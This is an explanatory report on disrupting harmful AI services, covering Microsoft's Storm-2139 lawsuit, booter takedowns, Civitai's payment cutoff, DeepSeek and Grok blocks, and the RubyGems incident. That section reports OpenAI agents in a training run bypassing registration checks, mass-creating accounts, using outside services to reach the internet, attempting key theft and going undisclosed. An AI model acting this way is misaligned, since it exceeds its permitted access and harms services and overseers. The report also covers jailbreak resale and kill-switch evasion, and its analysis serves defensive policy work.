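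Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. That was three months after the last misuse of keys that the complaint dates precisely. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that such cases start slowly because Microsoft tries to map all the domain names and network addresses a group uses before asking for an emergency order. A partial seizure has little chance of stopping the group.

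Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, and the court made it public in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Secrecy matters in these cases because criminals who hear of a seizure in advance can move their website.

Microsoft relied on laws against computer fraud, circumventing copyright protection, trademark abuse and racketeering, none of them written for AI. It could use them because the group had broken into its computers and produced images whose hidden data identified Microsoft as the source. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server doesn't break into anyone's computers, so the model's developer would have far fewer grounds to sue.

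Most of the defendants lived abroad, but the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net. The organisations that run those endings are both based in Reston, Virginia, as the complaint points out, so a US judge can act through them against a website wherever its owner lives. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that the judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme.

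By then Microsoft had replaced the keys, so the website was probably more useful as evidence than for stopping the images. Masada said it would help identify the people involved, show how they made money and reveal other parts of the network. On 27 February 2025, 70 days after filing, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had traced two more people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

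After the unsealing, members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. Microsoft called these reactions evidence of a powerful deterrent, but they show only that the members were frightened. The company has given no figures for the trade in stolen keys before and after the lawsuit. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end.

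In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases that runs to June 2026, lists no arrests in the Storm-2139 case. It records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two cases about stolen passwords. Prosecuting Storm-2139 would need the cooperation of several countries, including Iran, which is unlikely to help an American prosecutor.

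### Three kinds of criminal AI service

Storm-2139 sold stolen access to a hosted model. Other sellers pay for their own account with a developer, jailbreak the model and resell access. A third group runs an open-weight model, with its restrictions removed, on rented servers and charges for access. The customer may see the same chat window in each case, but the firms that can close the service differ.

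| Product | Who can stop it, and how | What the seller needs to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to a hosted model | The hosting company or the robbed customer, by replacing the key | Another stolen key |
| Resold jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer, by closing the seller's accounts and blocking the technique | A new account and, if the developer has blocked the old technique, a new one |
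| Unrestricted open-weight model on rented servers | The hosting company, by suspending the account, or the police, by seizing the machines | Another server and a copy of the weights |

A resold jailbreak may be the easiest of the three to detect, because all the buyers' requests reach the developer through the seller's few accounts. But closing those accounts achieves little if the seller can easily open more. In a May 2026 case over certificates that make malicious software look trustworthy, two defendants allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts, according to the legal blog Internet Cases. Blocking the jailbreak itself, as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique in June 2026, affects every seller who uses it.

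A criminal AI service's name may not reveal whether it runs on a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums offered a chatbot called WormGPT, reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. The seller closed it that August after press reports about who was behind it, and others took over the name. In 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks reported that one later WormGPT was a jailbroken version of xAI's Grok and another used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could close the account behind the Grok version, but Mistral had no comparable control over Mixtral. Investigators therefore need to identify the underlying model before they know whom to contact.

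Sellers of an open-weight model depend on the companies that rent them servers. Most hosting companies comply when the police ask them to take something down. Some, known as bulletproof hosts, resist such requests, which attracts criminals. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* describes one that had ignored warnings from German, Canadian and Australian law enforcement agencies. From March 2026, when a customer received a takedown request, it offered to move them to another shell company and switch their server back on.

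The police had to seize the physical machines. Officers raided a data centre in Limburg in an operation by the FBI and the German and Dutch authorities, and removed dozens of servers that hosted hundreds of virtual ones. They also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, though bulletproof hosts seldom ask for real names. No arrests had been announced when TechRadar reported the raid. The article doesn't mention AI, but a raid like this would also stop an AI service running on those machines.

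### Takedowns in 2026

Microsoft's timeline lists four takedowns in the first half of 2026. None targeted a seller of AI models, but RedVDS came close. The service, closed in January, rented cheap, disposable Windows desktops to criminals, who also used generative AI to choose victims and create material for impersonating people. Microsoft links it to about $70 million in reported fraud losses in the United States since March 2025, including $7.3 million lost by one pharmaceutical company.

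Microsoft worked with Europol and American, British and German law enforcement to seize RedVDS's infrastructure and take down its sales sites. That removed the desktops, but the criminals could still use the AI tools from another computer. A month later, Microsoft, Europol and other agencies seized 330 domains belonging to Tycoon 2FA, a password-stealing service that had harmed an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023.

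Microsoft's timeline does not show how much of either service came back. The company plans for services to return, and describes disruption as "often continuous, not one-and-done". In some cases a court appoints a monitor, which lets the company act quickly against new domains. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, the monitor served until June 2025, three and a half years after the first seizure.

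Storm-1152 is the only AI-related case in the timeline with a measured result. This group in Vietnam used automation and AI to create about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent. That figure comes from Microsoft and does not show how long the fall lasted.

### How long a takedown lasts

Better evidence comes from an older criminal market. Websites called booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Their customers, often teenagers, have little technical skill and pay a few dollars a month. Police have seized booters in several large operations, and researchers can count the attacks before and after.

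*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of domain seizures. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating. Of these booters, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but traffic to the new domains was 80 to 90 per cent lower than to the old ones.

The researchers measured attacks with four independent sources, including decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful equipment. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. One set of decoys recorded a drop from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000. The fall lasted six weeks at most, and the same decoys then recorded attacks above their earlier level. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may have caused only part of the fall.

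On 5 May 2023 law enforcement seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had also lost domains in December. All 11 returned, half within 42 hours, and the researchers found no clear effect on attacks. The operators who remained were better prepared. They had also begun to move to domains registered outside the United States, which were harder to seize. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second.

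The seized sites struggled to win back their customers, so most of the recovery probably came from elsewhere. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites, survived both waves, and small new sites filled the gap. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in 2018, APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) found that the misconfigured computers that booters use to amplify their traffic probably stayed online. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one seized booter moved to an address registered six months earlier and was back among the world's million most visited sites within three days.

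Discouraging customers worked for longer in one earlier campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people searching for booters that using them was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and that attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries rose. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Many booter customers wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal, so they learned something from the warning. Some people who make fake images of celebrities may also not know the law, but someone who buys a chatbot for invoice fraud surely knows that fraud is a crime.

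The comparison with AI depends on which part of a service the authorities can remove. Revoking stolen keys cuts off access to the model, so a service like Storm-2139's should find it harder to return than a booter did after losing its website. A service that runs an unrestricted open-weight model is more like a booter. The seller keeps the weights when the police take the website, and can return as soon as another company rents them a server. The booters' loss of customers is more encouraging, because buyers of illegal AI also have to trust a site that might be run by the police.

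Six weeks of fewer attacks can still be useful. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers, says that short disruptions are most useful during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks are more frequent. For a hosted model, six weeks may be enough to fix the weakness that criminals were exploiting. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block Amazon's jailbreak. An open-weight model can't be fixed this way, so a pause mainly gives likely victims time to strengthen their defences.

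The campaign against booters has continued. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists reports from April 2026 that officials had seized 53 more domains and that European police had emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop the attacks.

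## Cutting off payments, accounts and credentials: Civitai and RubyGems

Payment companies can make it harder for a seller to earn money, even from its existing customers. In 2025 they used this power to get Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, to change its rules.

Cutting off payments works only on an operator who wants money. In May 2026, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a free public library of code. The agents had nothing to sell, so RubyGems had to close their accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

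### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai's users share image models and can run them on the site. They pay for images with Buzz, the site's own currency, or through a membership. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, people were using the site to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the outlet had reported several times before.

A shop that takes cards needs a payment processor, a company that collects the money and answers to banks and card networks for the kind of business it serves. In May 2025 Civitai banned certain types of adult content and tightened its rules on images of real people because its processor had asked for changes, but the processor was not satisfied. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, and the processor left a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments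 Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card.

Civitai then banned all content depicting real people. It told users that specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks, and that it had to complete the change within the week, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, another 404 Media article. Press reports about the images had not led to such a ban, but the loss of card payments did within days.

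Civitai kept running throughout. Before the cut-off, it sold annual memberships so customers could pay by card for a year in advance. It promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week, and expected to take cards again the next month. In October, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its version without adult content, had become a separate site that took credit cards. The main site kept its adult content, but users needed a different type of Buzz to generate it.

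The payment companies therefore changed what Civitai allowed without closing it. They could do this partly because a site that loses its processor can't easily switch to another, since most processors depend on the same few card networks. The Israeli military unit that Microsoft cut off, by contrast, could turn to a cloud provider with different rules. Tensor.Art, another site for image models, also restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who make such models were running out of easy places to host them.

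The models stayed in circulation after the ban. Civitai let uploaders access their banned files for a short time before deleting them, which gave them a chance to save copies. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it at home, since that didn't require a payment company.

### The flood at RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of reusable code, known as gems, for the programming language Ruby. Anyone can open an account and publish one. On 11 May 2026 the security company Mend.io detected more than 120 suspicious new packages, according to its article *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is on RubyGems' security team, removed them.

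While investigating how one source could publish so much, Mensfeld found a flaw that let the uploader create accounts in bulk. He wrote a fix, but before it went live the uploader used the flaw to open thousands of accounts and obtain a key for publishing from them. RubyGems then stopped all new registrations. The table combines the registry's notices, as copied in IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026), with a later reconstruction by independent researchers.

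| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 May | The agents upload their first package |
| 11–12 May | They submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May, 8:54 a.m. | RubyGems announces that it has closed registration |
| 13 May, 3:17 a.m. | RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped, and that it has blocked the accounts and removed more than 500 packages |
| 16 May, 5:12 a.m. | Registration reopens |
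| 26–27 May | The agents publish five more packages |
| 18 June | They upload another 83 |

The flood ended within about 18 hours of the first notice. Closing registration mattered because the agents could open accounts faster than staff could review them. While it was closed, the agents couldn't replace the accounts that staff blocked. Programmers who already had accounts could still publish and install packages.

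RubyGems kept registration closed for three more days while it arranged a firewall and tighter limits on how fast anyone could create accounts. The small number of later uploads may mean that these limits helped, or the agents may have had less use for the site. No published evidence settles the matter. It is also unclear whether the main flood ended because of the registry's measures or because the agents had finished their task. The same uncertainty applies to the end of the attack on Hugging Face.

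The package counts differ because RubyGems counted the packages it removed, while the researchers counted those the agents submitted. Mend.io, which sells the monitoring tool that found the first batch, refers to tens of thousands in its article, a figure that neither of the other counts supports.

### Who sent the packages

The Hacker News (2026) reported in May, on the day of the closure, that the culprit was unknown. The packages fetched public pages from the websites of three London councils (Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth). The security company Socket considered whether the packages were spam, an experimental worm, a badly behaved data collector or a deliberate test of the registry.

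The agents seem to have been trying to reach the internet. RubyDoc.info, a separate service, automatically builds documentation for packages on RubyGems, and the agents got it to run their code and fetch web pages. They then published what they had collected as new packages, using the RubyGems registry as free storage.

On 11 September, four months after the flood, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed it to agents that OpenAI was running internally. They based this on the packages, hundreds of which had "oai" in their names. A detection tool rated a sample as entirely AI-generated. The packages also resembled the work of agents that had used a German wiki as a message board in the same month as the flood. Both groups used the same retrieval methods, and when the RubyGems agents returned in June, they opened 49 of the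 same files as the wiki agents.

The "oai" in the names is weak evidence, because anyone could have typed it to mislead investigators. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the agents in that case were its own. RubyGems said it could not establish the attribution from its own evidence, according to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*.

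OpenAI then said that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) adds that this happened during a training run.

The statement does not cover everything the researchers allege. They found code that tried to steal other users' keys through a flaw unknown at the time, and files with names such as "evil.rb" and "exploit.rb". The agents may have used harmful methods for benign tasks. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts to steal keys succeeded. The use of the registry by OpenAI's agents is firmly established, but the evidence that they were responsible for any particular package, or for the attempted thefts, is mainly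 the researchers' reading of the code.

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison thinks that either OpenAI could not find the incident in its own records, even after the Hugging Face attack, or it knew and chose to say nothing. The registry could block accounts without knowing whose agents had opened them, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. RubyGems might have prevented the agents' return in June if it had known whom to call in May.

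### How to cut off an agent

Cutting off an agent's access to outside services takes four steps.

1. **Find its credentials.** The organisation that runs the agent lists every account and key it gave the agent, then searches for any that the agent obtained by itself, as OpenAI had to do after the July attack. An outside service has to work from its own records. At RubyGems this was easier than usual because, as Socket found, some of the packages had publishing keys written into them.
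2. **Revoke them.** The service that issued a key has to cancel it. Deleting the key from the agent's files is not enough, since the agent may have copied it or passed it to another agent.
3. **End open sessions.** Many services check a password or key once and then issue a temporary token, which they accept until it expires. If the token lasts an hour and staff cancel only the password, the agent may be able to continue for most of that hour. Staff need to cancel the token as well, or block the agent's connection until it expires.
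4. **Stop new accounts.** The service can close registration, limit how many accounts one source may open, or require proof of identity.

The organisation running the agent should stop the program or disconnect its machine before cancelling its keys. If staff cancel keys one at a time while the agent is working, it can use the remaining keys to make more. They should also keep the logs and cancel the keys from a computer the agent has not touched, as Adlam advises teams that find a malicious package in their systems.

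Revoking a credential does not undo changes already made with it, so someone has to look for each one. Adlam warns Ruby programmers that cancelling a stolen key will not remove an owner the thief has added to a package, or undo a change to who can publish it. In a company's systems, an agent might have created an email forwarding rule or scheduled a program to run the next week.

In July 2026 RubyGems disclosed a fault that could send one user's key to another person for up to an hour after a login. It repaired the fault and revoked the older type of key on a large scale, so users who published with one had to replace it. The fault did not affect newer keys with narrow permissions or temporary credentials that expire automatically. An organisation that gives its agents only these newer keys or temporary credentials has less to find and cancel in an emergency.

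Companies now sell software for doing this. Axios describes "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, which is owned by the business software company Salesforce. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims that the stop works "even if the agent tries to evade it", but Axios cites no independent test. The claim is plausible for credentials the product manages. It is hard to see how the product could block an account an agent had opened on an outside website without the company's knowledge, as the agents at RubyGems did.

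A ThoughtSpot executive argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that companies should learn which credentials and network routes each agent can access, so that they can cut off one agent without stopping the rest of the business. He gives RubyGems as an example. A list of credentials would have helped little there, because the agents created their own credentials. Knowing the network routes would have helped more, since the agents had to reach RubyGems from OpenAI's machines.

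### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An agent that uses someone else's account is harder to cut off than one with its own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the July agents used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. Replacing a credential stops such an agent only until it finds another, as with the keys stolen from Microsoft's customers.

People can also willingly let an agent use their accounts, as many already do with email and shopping. The service may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the owner's. If the agent causes harm, the service has to block the owner too or ask the owner to stop the agent.

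### Identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use it to look up relevant information. One reason for the proposal is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the login standards that websites already use so that an agent could show who had authorised it and for what. A service could then refuse any action outside that permission, and the person who gave it could withdraw it without changing their own password.

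Attribution took four months at RubyGems, and an identifier that led to a contact at OpenAI could have reduced that to a phone call. But the agents bypassed the registry's email check to open accounts, and they probably would not have volunteered an identifier that restricted them. Identifiers would work better if services refused software that lacked them, but services would then need a way to tell software from people. Asking everyone for proof of identity would catch more agents, but it would also shut out people who want to publish code anonymously.

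The agents themselves put a crude identifier, "oai", in the package names. It was public from 8 May, but no published account connected it to OpenAI until September. An identifier is useful in an emergency only if the service checks it and the organisation it identifies responds.

### Payments by agents

Card networks have begun to build ways of identifying AI agents into their payment systems. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce the same week. Both give the agent a token that replaces the card number and that the customer can restrict, for example with a spending limit. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop check a digital signature to see whether a request comes from an approved agent.

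If a travel agent program starts buying tickets nobody asked for, the bank can cancel that program's token without blocking the customer's card. The signature also gives the shop a reason to treat the agent differently from an unknown program that fills in the payment form.

Neither system stops an agent that pays as a person would. A criminal can give an agent a stolen card number to type into a website, and the bank then has to rely on its usual fraud checks. The new systems will contain a faulty agent with an honest owner much better than one set up for fraud.

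### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency lets a service such as Civitai take payments without a card processor, but governments can sometimes still have the money frozen. Tether and Circle issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Both companies can freeze the tokens held at a particular address so the holder can't spend them. In August 2022 Circle froze USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of payments, after the US government imposed sanctions on it. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires the stablecoin issuers it covers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders.

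Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it. The stablecoin DAI is issued by software, and the token has no freezing function. A holder who expects a freeze can exchange USDC for either, often within minutes, so a freeze works best without warning. Once the holder has switched, the main place left to stop the money is an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because a regulated exchange has to identify its customers and can refuse a withdrawal. An AI agent that pays only for other digital services may never need to convert its money.

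### Harm to legitimate users and the lack of due process

Measures against accounts usually affect some innocent people. RubyGems limited this well, because its closure affected only people who wanted to register during those four days. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a similar library for the programming language Python, took a longer-lasting measure in June 2025. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that it barred the whole email domain inbox.ru after a spam campaign created more than 250 accounts and 1,500 projects. The ban also stopped honest people from registering with an inbox.ru address.

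Refusing payments is less precise, because a processor serves a whole business. When Civitai lost its processor, customers who made landscapes could no longer pay by card, and neither could those who made pornography. The separate site of October 2025 let customers who wanted no adult content pay by card, but Civitai had to split its business to offer it.

The processor also acted under its own rules, so no court or regulator had to find that Civitai had broken a law. Much adult content is legal. A processor may reasonably drop a customer that brings more complaints and legal risk than its fees are worth. But the decision can put a website out of business, and the website has no independent body to appeal to. Civitai changed its policies to meet the processor's requests and still lost the service, a day earlier than it had been told to expect.

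A government may want to use payment cutoffs because a processor can refuse a site without evidence that would stand up in court. Officials could quietly ask a processor to drop a site they dislike, which carries the same danger as an informal request to a cloud provider. It would be fairer to obtain a court ruling that particular material is illegal and send the ruling to the processor. This would take longer than the few weeks in which Civitai changed its rules, but the site would know exactly what it had to remove.

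## Blocking AI services run from abroad: DeepSeek and Grok

A government that wants to restrict a foreign AI service can order the company to change it, ask other firms to stop distributing it, or tell domestic internet providers to block it. In 2025 several governments acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and in January 2026 others acted against Grok. Most of these measures left people some way to use the services.

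Privacy regulators objected to DeepSeek because it sent its users' data to China, so the people at risk were mainly the users. Grok's users were making sexual images of other people. A national block can keep people in a country from using a service, but it can't stop someone abroad from using Grok to make sexual images of them.

### Italy orders DeepSeek to stop

DeepSeek released its phone app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Millions of people downloaded it within days, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from Italy's data protection authority. On 28 January the authority asked the company for information. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed the app from Italian app stores.

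According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority then found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of a cyberattack, and people who already had accounts could use the service as before. The authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, which would have required it to stop serving them.

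The order did not end the service. AGCM (2025), a decision by Italy's competition authority, notes that DeepSeek has no offices outside China and that people in Italy have been able to reach its web chat since November 2023. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, the authority's officials asked the chatbot a question and recorded its answer. They were investigating whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that its model can invent facts.

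DeepSeek cooperated with the competition authority. It attended a hearing in September and promised a permanent warning in Italian, as well as Italian terms of use shown by default to visitors with an Italian internet address. The authority said this would be the first version of the site adapted to any country. If DeepSeek could recognise Italian visitors well enough to show them Italian terms, it could also have refused them service.

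DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy, then offered another a site adapted for Italians. Its responses probably differed because a warning banner takes little effort to add, while the privacy order required the company to give up its Italian users or change how it handled their data.

### South Korea and Germany

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission suspended new downloads of DeepSeek from 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. The apps were removed from South Korea's app stores, and the company agreed to work with the commission before relaunching them, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could still use it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025), and the website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South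 Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The commission could only advise existing users not to enter personal information.

In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission after its January launch, according to The Sun Malaysia. The suspension made little difference to people determined to use DeepSeek, but the company did change its practices. By the time downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension, DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

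On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for those transfers (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp did not fine the company because she could not have enforced a penalty in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore.

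On 27 June, Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform. The platform must review the report promptly but makes its own decision. Both companies refused to block the app, according to the annual report of her office, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (*Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*). Her office planned to file a complaint with the companies. If that failed, it could go to a dispute-settlement body, whose decisions do not bind either side.

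The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should judge complicated privacy disputes, and warns that non-binding notices could make an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. Kamp's office calls its approach pragmatic. The critics have a good point about competence, because a store's reviewer can recognise an illegal image by looking at it, but judging a data transfer takes knowledge of Chinese law and of DeepSeek's contracts, which the regulator can more easily obtain. A binding order would return the judgement to the regulator or a court, but would take longer.

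| Country | Measure in 2025 | What changed for users | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to the company, 30 January | No downloads from the Italian stores | Website and existing accounts |
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, 15 February | No downloads from the Korean stores for 72 days | Website and installed apps |
| Germany | Notice to Apple and Google, 27 June | Nothing | App and website |

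The app left the stores only in the two countries where DeepSeek removed it or cooperated, and by then many people had already installed it. DeepSeek had more than 50 million downloads from Google Play by July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *'The transfer of user data by DeepSeek to China is unlawful'*, but that figure is worldwide and does not show how much use fell in any one country.

People in all three countries could also download DeepSeek's model weights and run them on their own machines. This did not undermine the regulators' aim, since running a model this way sends no data to China. If the danger had been something the model could do, the weights would have been the largest gap in the block.

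### Grok's images of real people

Around the turn of 2026, people on X were asking Grok to sexualize photographs of women and children. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of such images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026). Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that journalists who asked about the problem at first received only the reply "legacy media lies".

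On 9 January Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. TechSpot reports that the restriction stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app, and nothing changed in Grok's separate app.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the same the next day, making them the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Indonesian ministry said it was protecting women, children and the wider community from fake pornography, and asked X for an explanation, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026) reports. Malaysia's communications regulator had already received replies from X on 7 and 9 January, but complained that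 both relied on users to report harmful images and did not address the risks in the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive.

Other authorities investigated without blocking the service. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California announced one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

X announced its main changes late on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. X would also geoblock the generation of such images, refusing requests from users in places where the images were illegal. DW quotes the company's statement, and TechSpot names the UK as one of those places.

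The next afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures by clicking on them and choosing edit. Staff at The Verge could still undress people in images. X's announcement had not mentioned Grok's own website. Officials therefore need people who can test a service after a company says the problem is fixed.

Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January, after nearly two weeks. Indonesia did so by 1 February, after X submitted a written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse. An Indonesian official said the commitment was a basis for evaluation and did not end supervision, according to APSN (2026).

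It is hard to know which pressure worked. X limited image generation to subscribers before any country had blocked Grok, so public criticism may have been enough for that step. The changes of 14 January came after two blocks and a British investigation, and on the same day as California's announcement. The ban on editing covered all users, so countries that only investigated got much the same improvement as those that blocked the service. People in the countries that only investigated could also keep using Grok for harmless purposes, while Indonesians and Malaysians lost it for two or three weeks. But the blocks may have helped cause the changes.

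The blocks gave Indonesian and Malaysian women limited protection in the meantime. People elsewhere could still make images of them, and only X could prevent that. X itself also stayed online, so anyone could see the images.

### How the blocks work

To open a website, a phone first uses a lookup service to find the numerical address for the site's name, then sends its request to that address. A government can tell internet providers to refuse the lookup or to discard traffic to the address.

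Many websites share IP addresses because they use the same content delivery companies, so blocking an address can also cut off unrelated sites. Refusing to look up a site's domain name is more precise but easier to avoid, since a user can choose a different lookup service in a phone's settings.

| Block | Who applies it | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the lookup or the address | Internet providers | A virtual private network (VPN), or a different lookup service if only the lookup is blocked |
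| Geoblocking | The AI company | A VPN |
| App-store removal | Apple and Google, or the developer | The website, a store account registered in another country, or a direct download on Android |
| Payment refusal | Card networks and payment processors | A free version, cryptocurrency or somebody else's card |
| Sanctions | Every firm and person the law covers | Suppliers in countries that have not adopted the sanctions |

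A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the website receives that country's address. Companies can make VPNs less useful by also checking a customer's phone number, payment card or location signal. Geoblocking is still much easier than checking nationality, which the June 2026 order required Anthropic to do.

A service inside a larger one is harder to block. People can use Grok on its own website, which internet providers can block, and within X. The connection to X is encrypted, so a provider can see that someone is visiting X but not whether they are using Grok. To remove Grok from X, a government has to either block the whole social network or persuade the company to switch Grok off there. APSN reports that Malaysia suspended Grok on both X and xAI, but it is unclear how the suspension worked inside X.

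Card companies would have done little to DeepSeek by refusing payments, because its chatbot is free. Refusing payments might have worked against Grok after 9 January, when X limited image generation to paying subscribers. That change gave card companies the same kind of influence over X that made Civitai ban images of real people. It also made users easier to identify, which X gave as a reason for the change.

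Workarounds take some effort, and many people will not bother. The booter websites that came back after the FBI's seizures lost most of their visitors, although the new addresses were not difficult to find. A block on an AI chatbot probably also discourages casual users most. That would help more against a privacy risk spread across millions of people than against fraud or an attack, where a few determined users can do most of the damage and are the most likely to have a VPN.

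### What gives a state leverage

A state can enforce a fine most easily if the developer has staff, money or property in its territory. DeepSeek had none in Italy or Germany, so it could ignore the regulators' orders and they could not collect a fine. xAI had its headquarters in California, so California could sue the company in its own courts. X also had its European headquarters in Ireland, where the European Commission could enforce a fine against it.

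When a company has no local assets, a state has to rely on the company wanting access to its users. DeepSeek offered its service free in Italy and ran no advertising campaigns there, according to the Italian competition authority, so it lost little income by withdrawing the app. X earns money from advertising and subscriptions, which may explain why it made written promises to Indonesia. South Korea gave DeepSeek a reason to cooperate by making the suspension temporary and telling the company what it had to change. The Italian privacy order set no comparable conditions for the app's return.

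Market size is therefore only part of the explanation. How much a state demands also matters, as Italy's two authorities found. A state that asks for a warning banner will succeed more often than one that asks a company to move its data. Asking a foreign developer to withdraw a dangerous model would be a much larger demand, and these cases offer little reason to expect the developer to agree.

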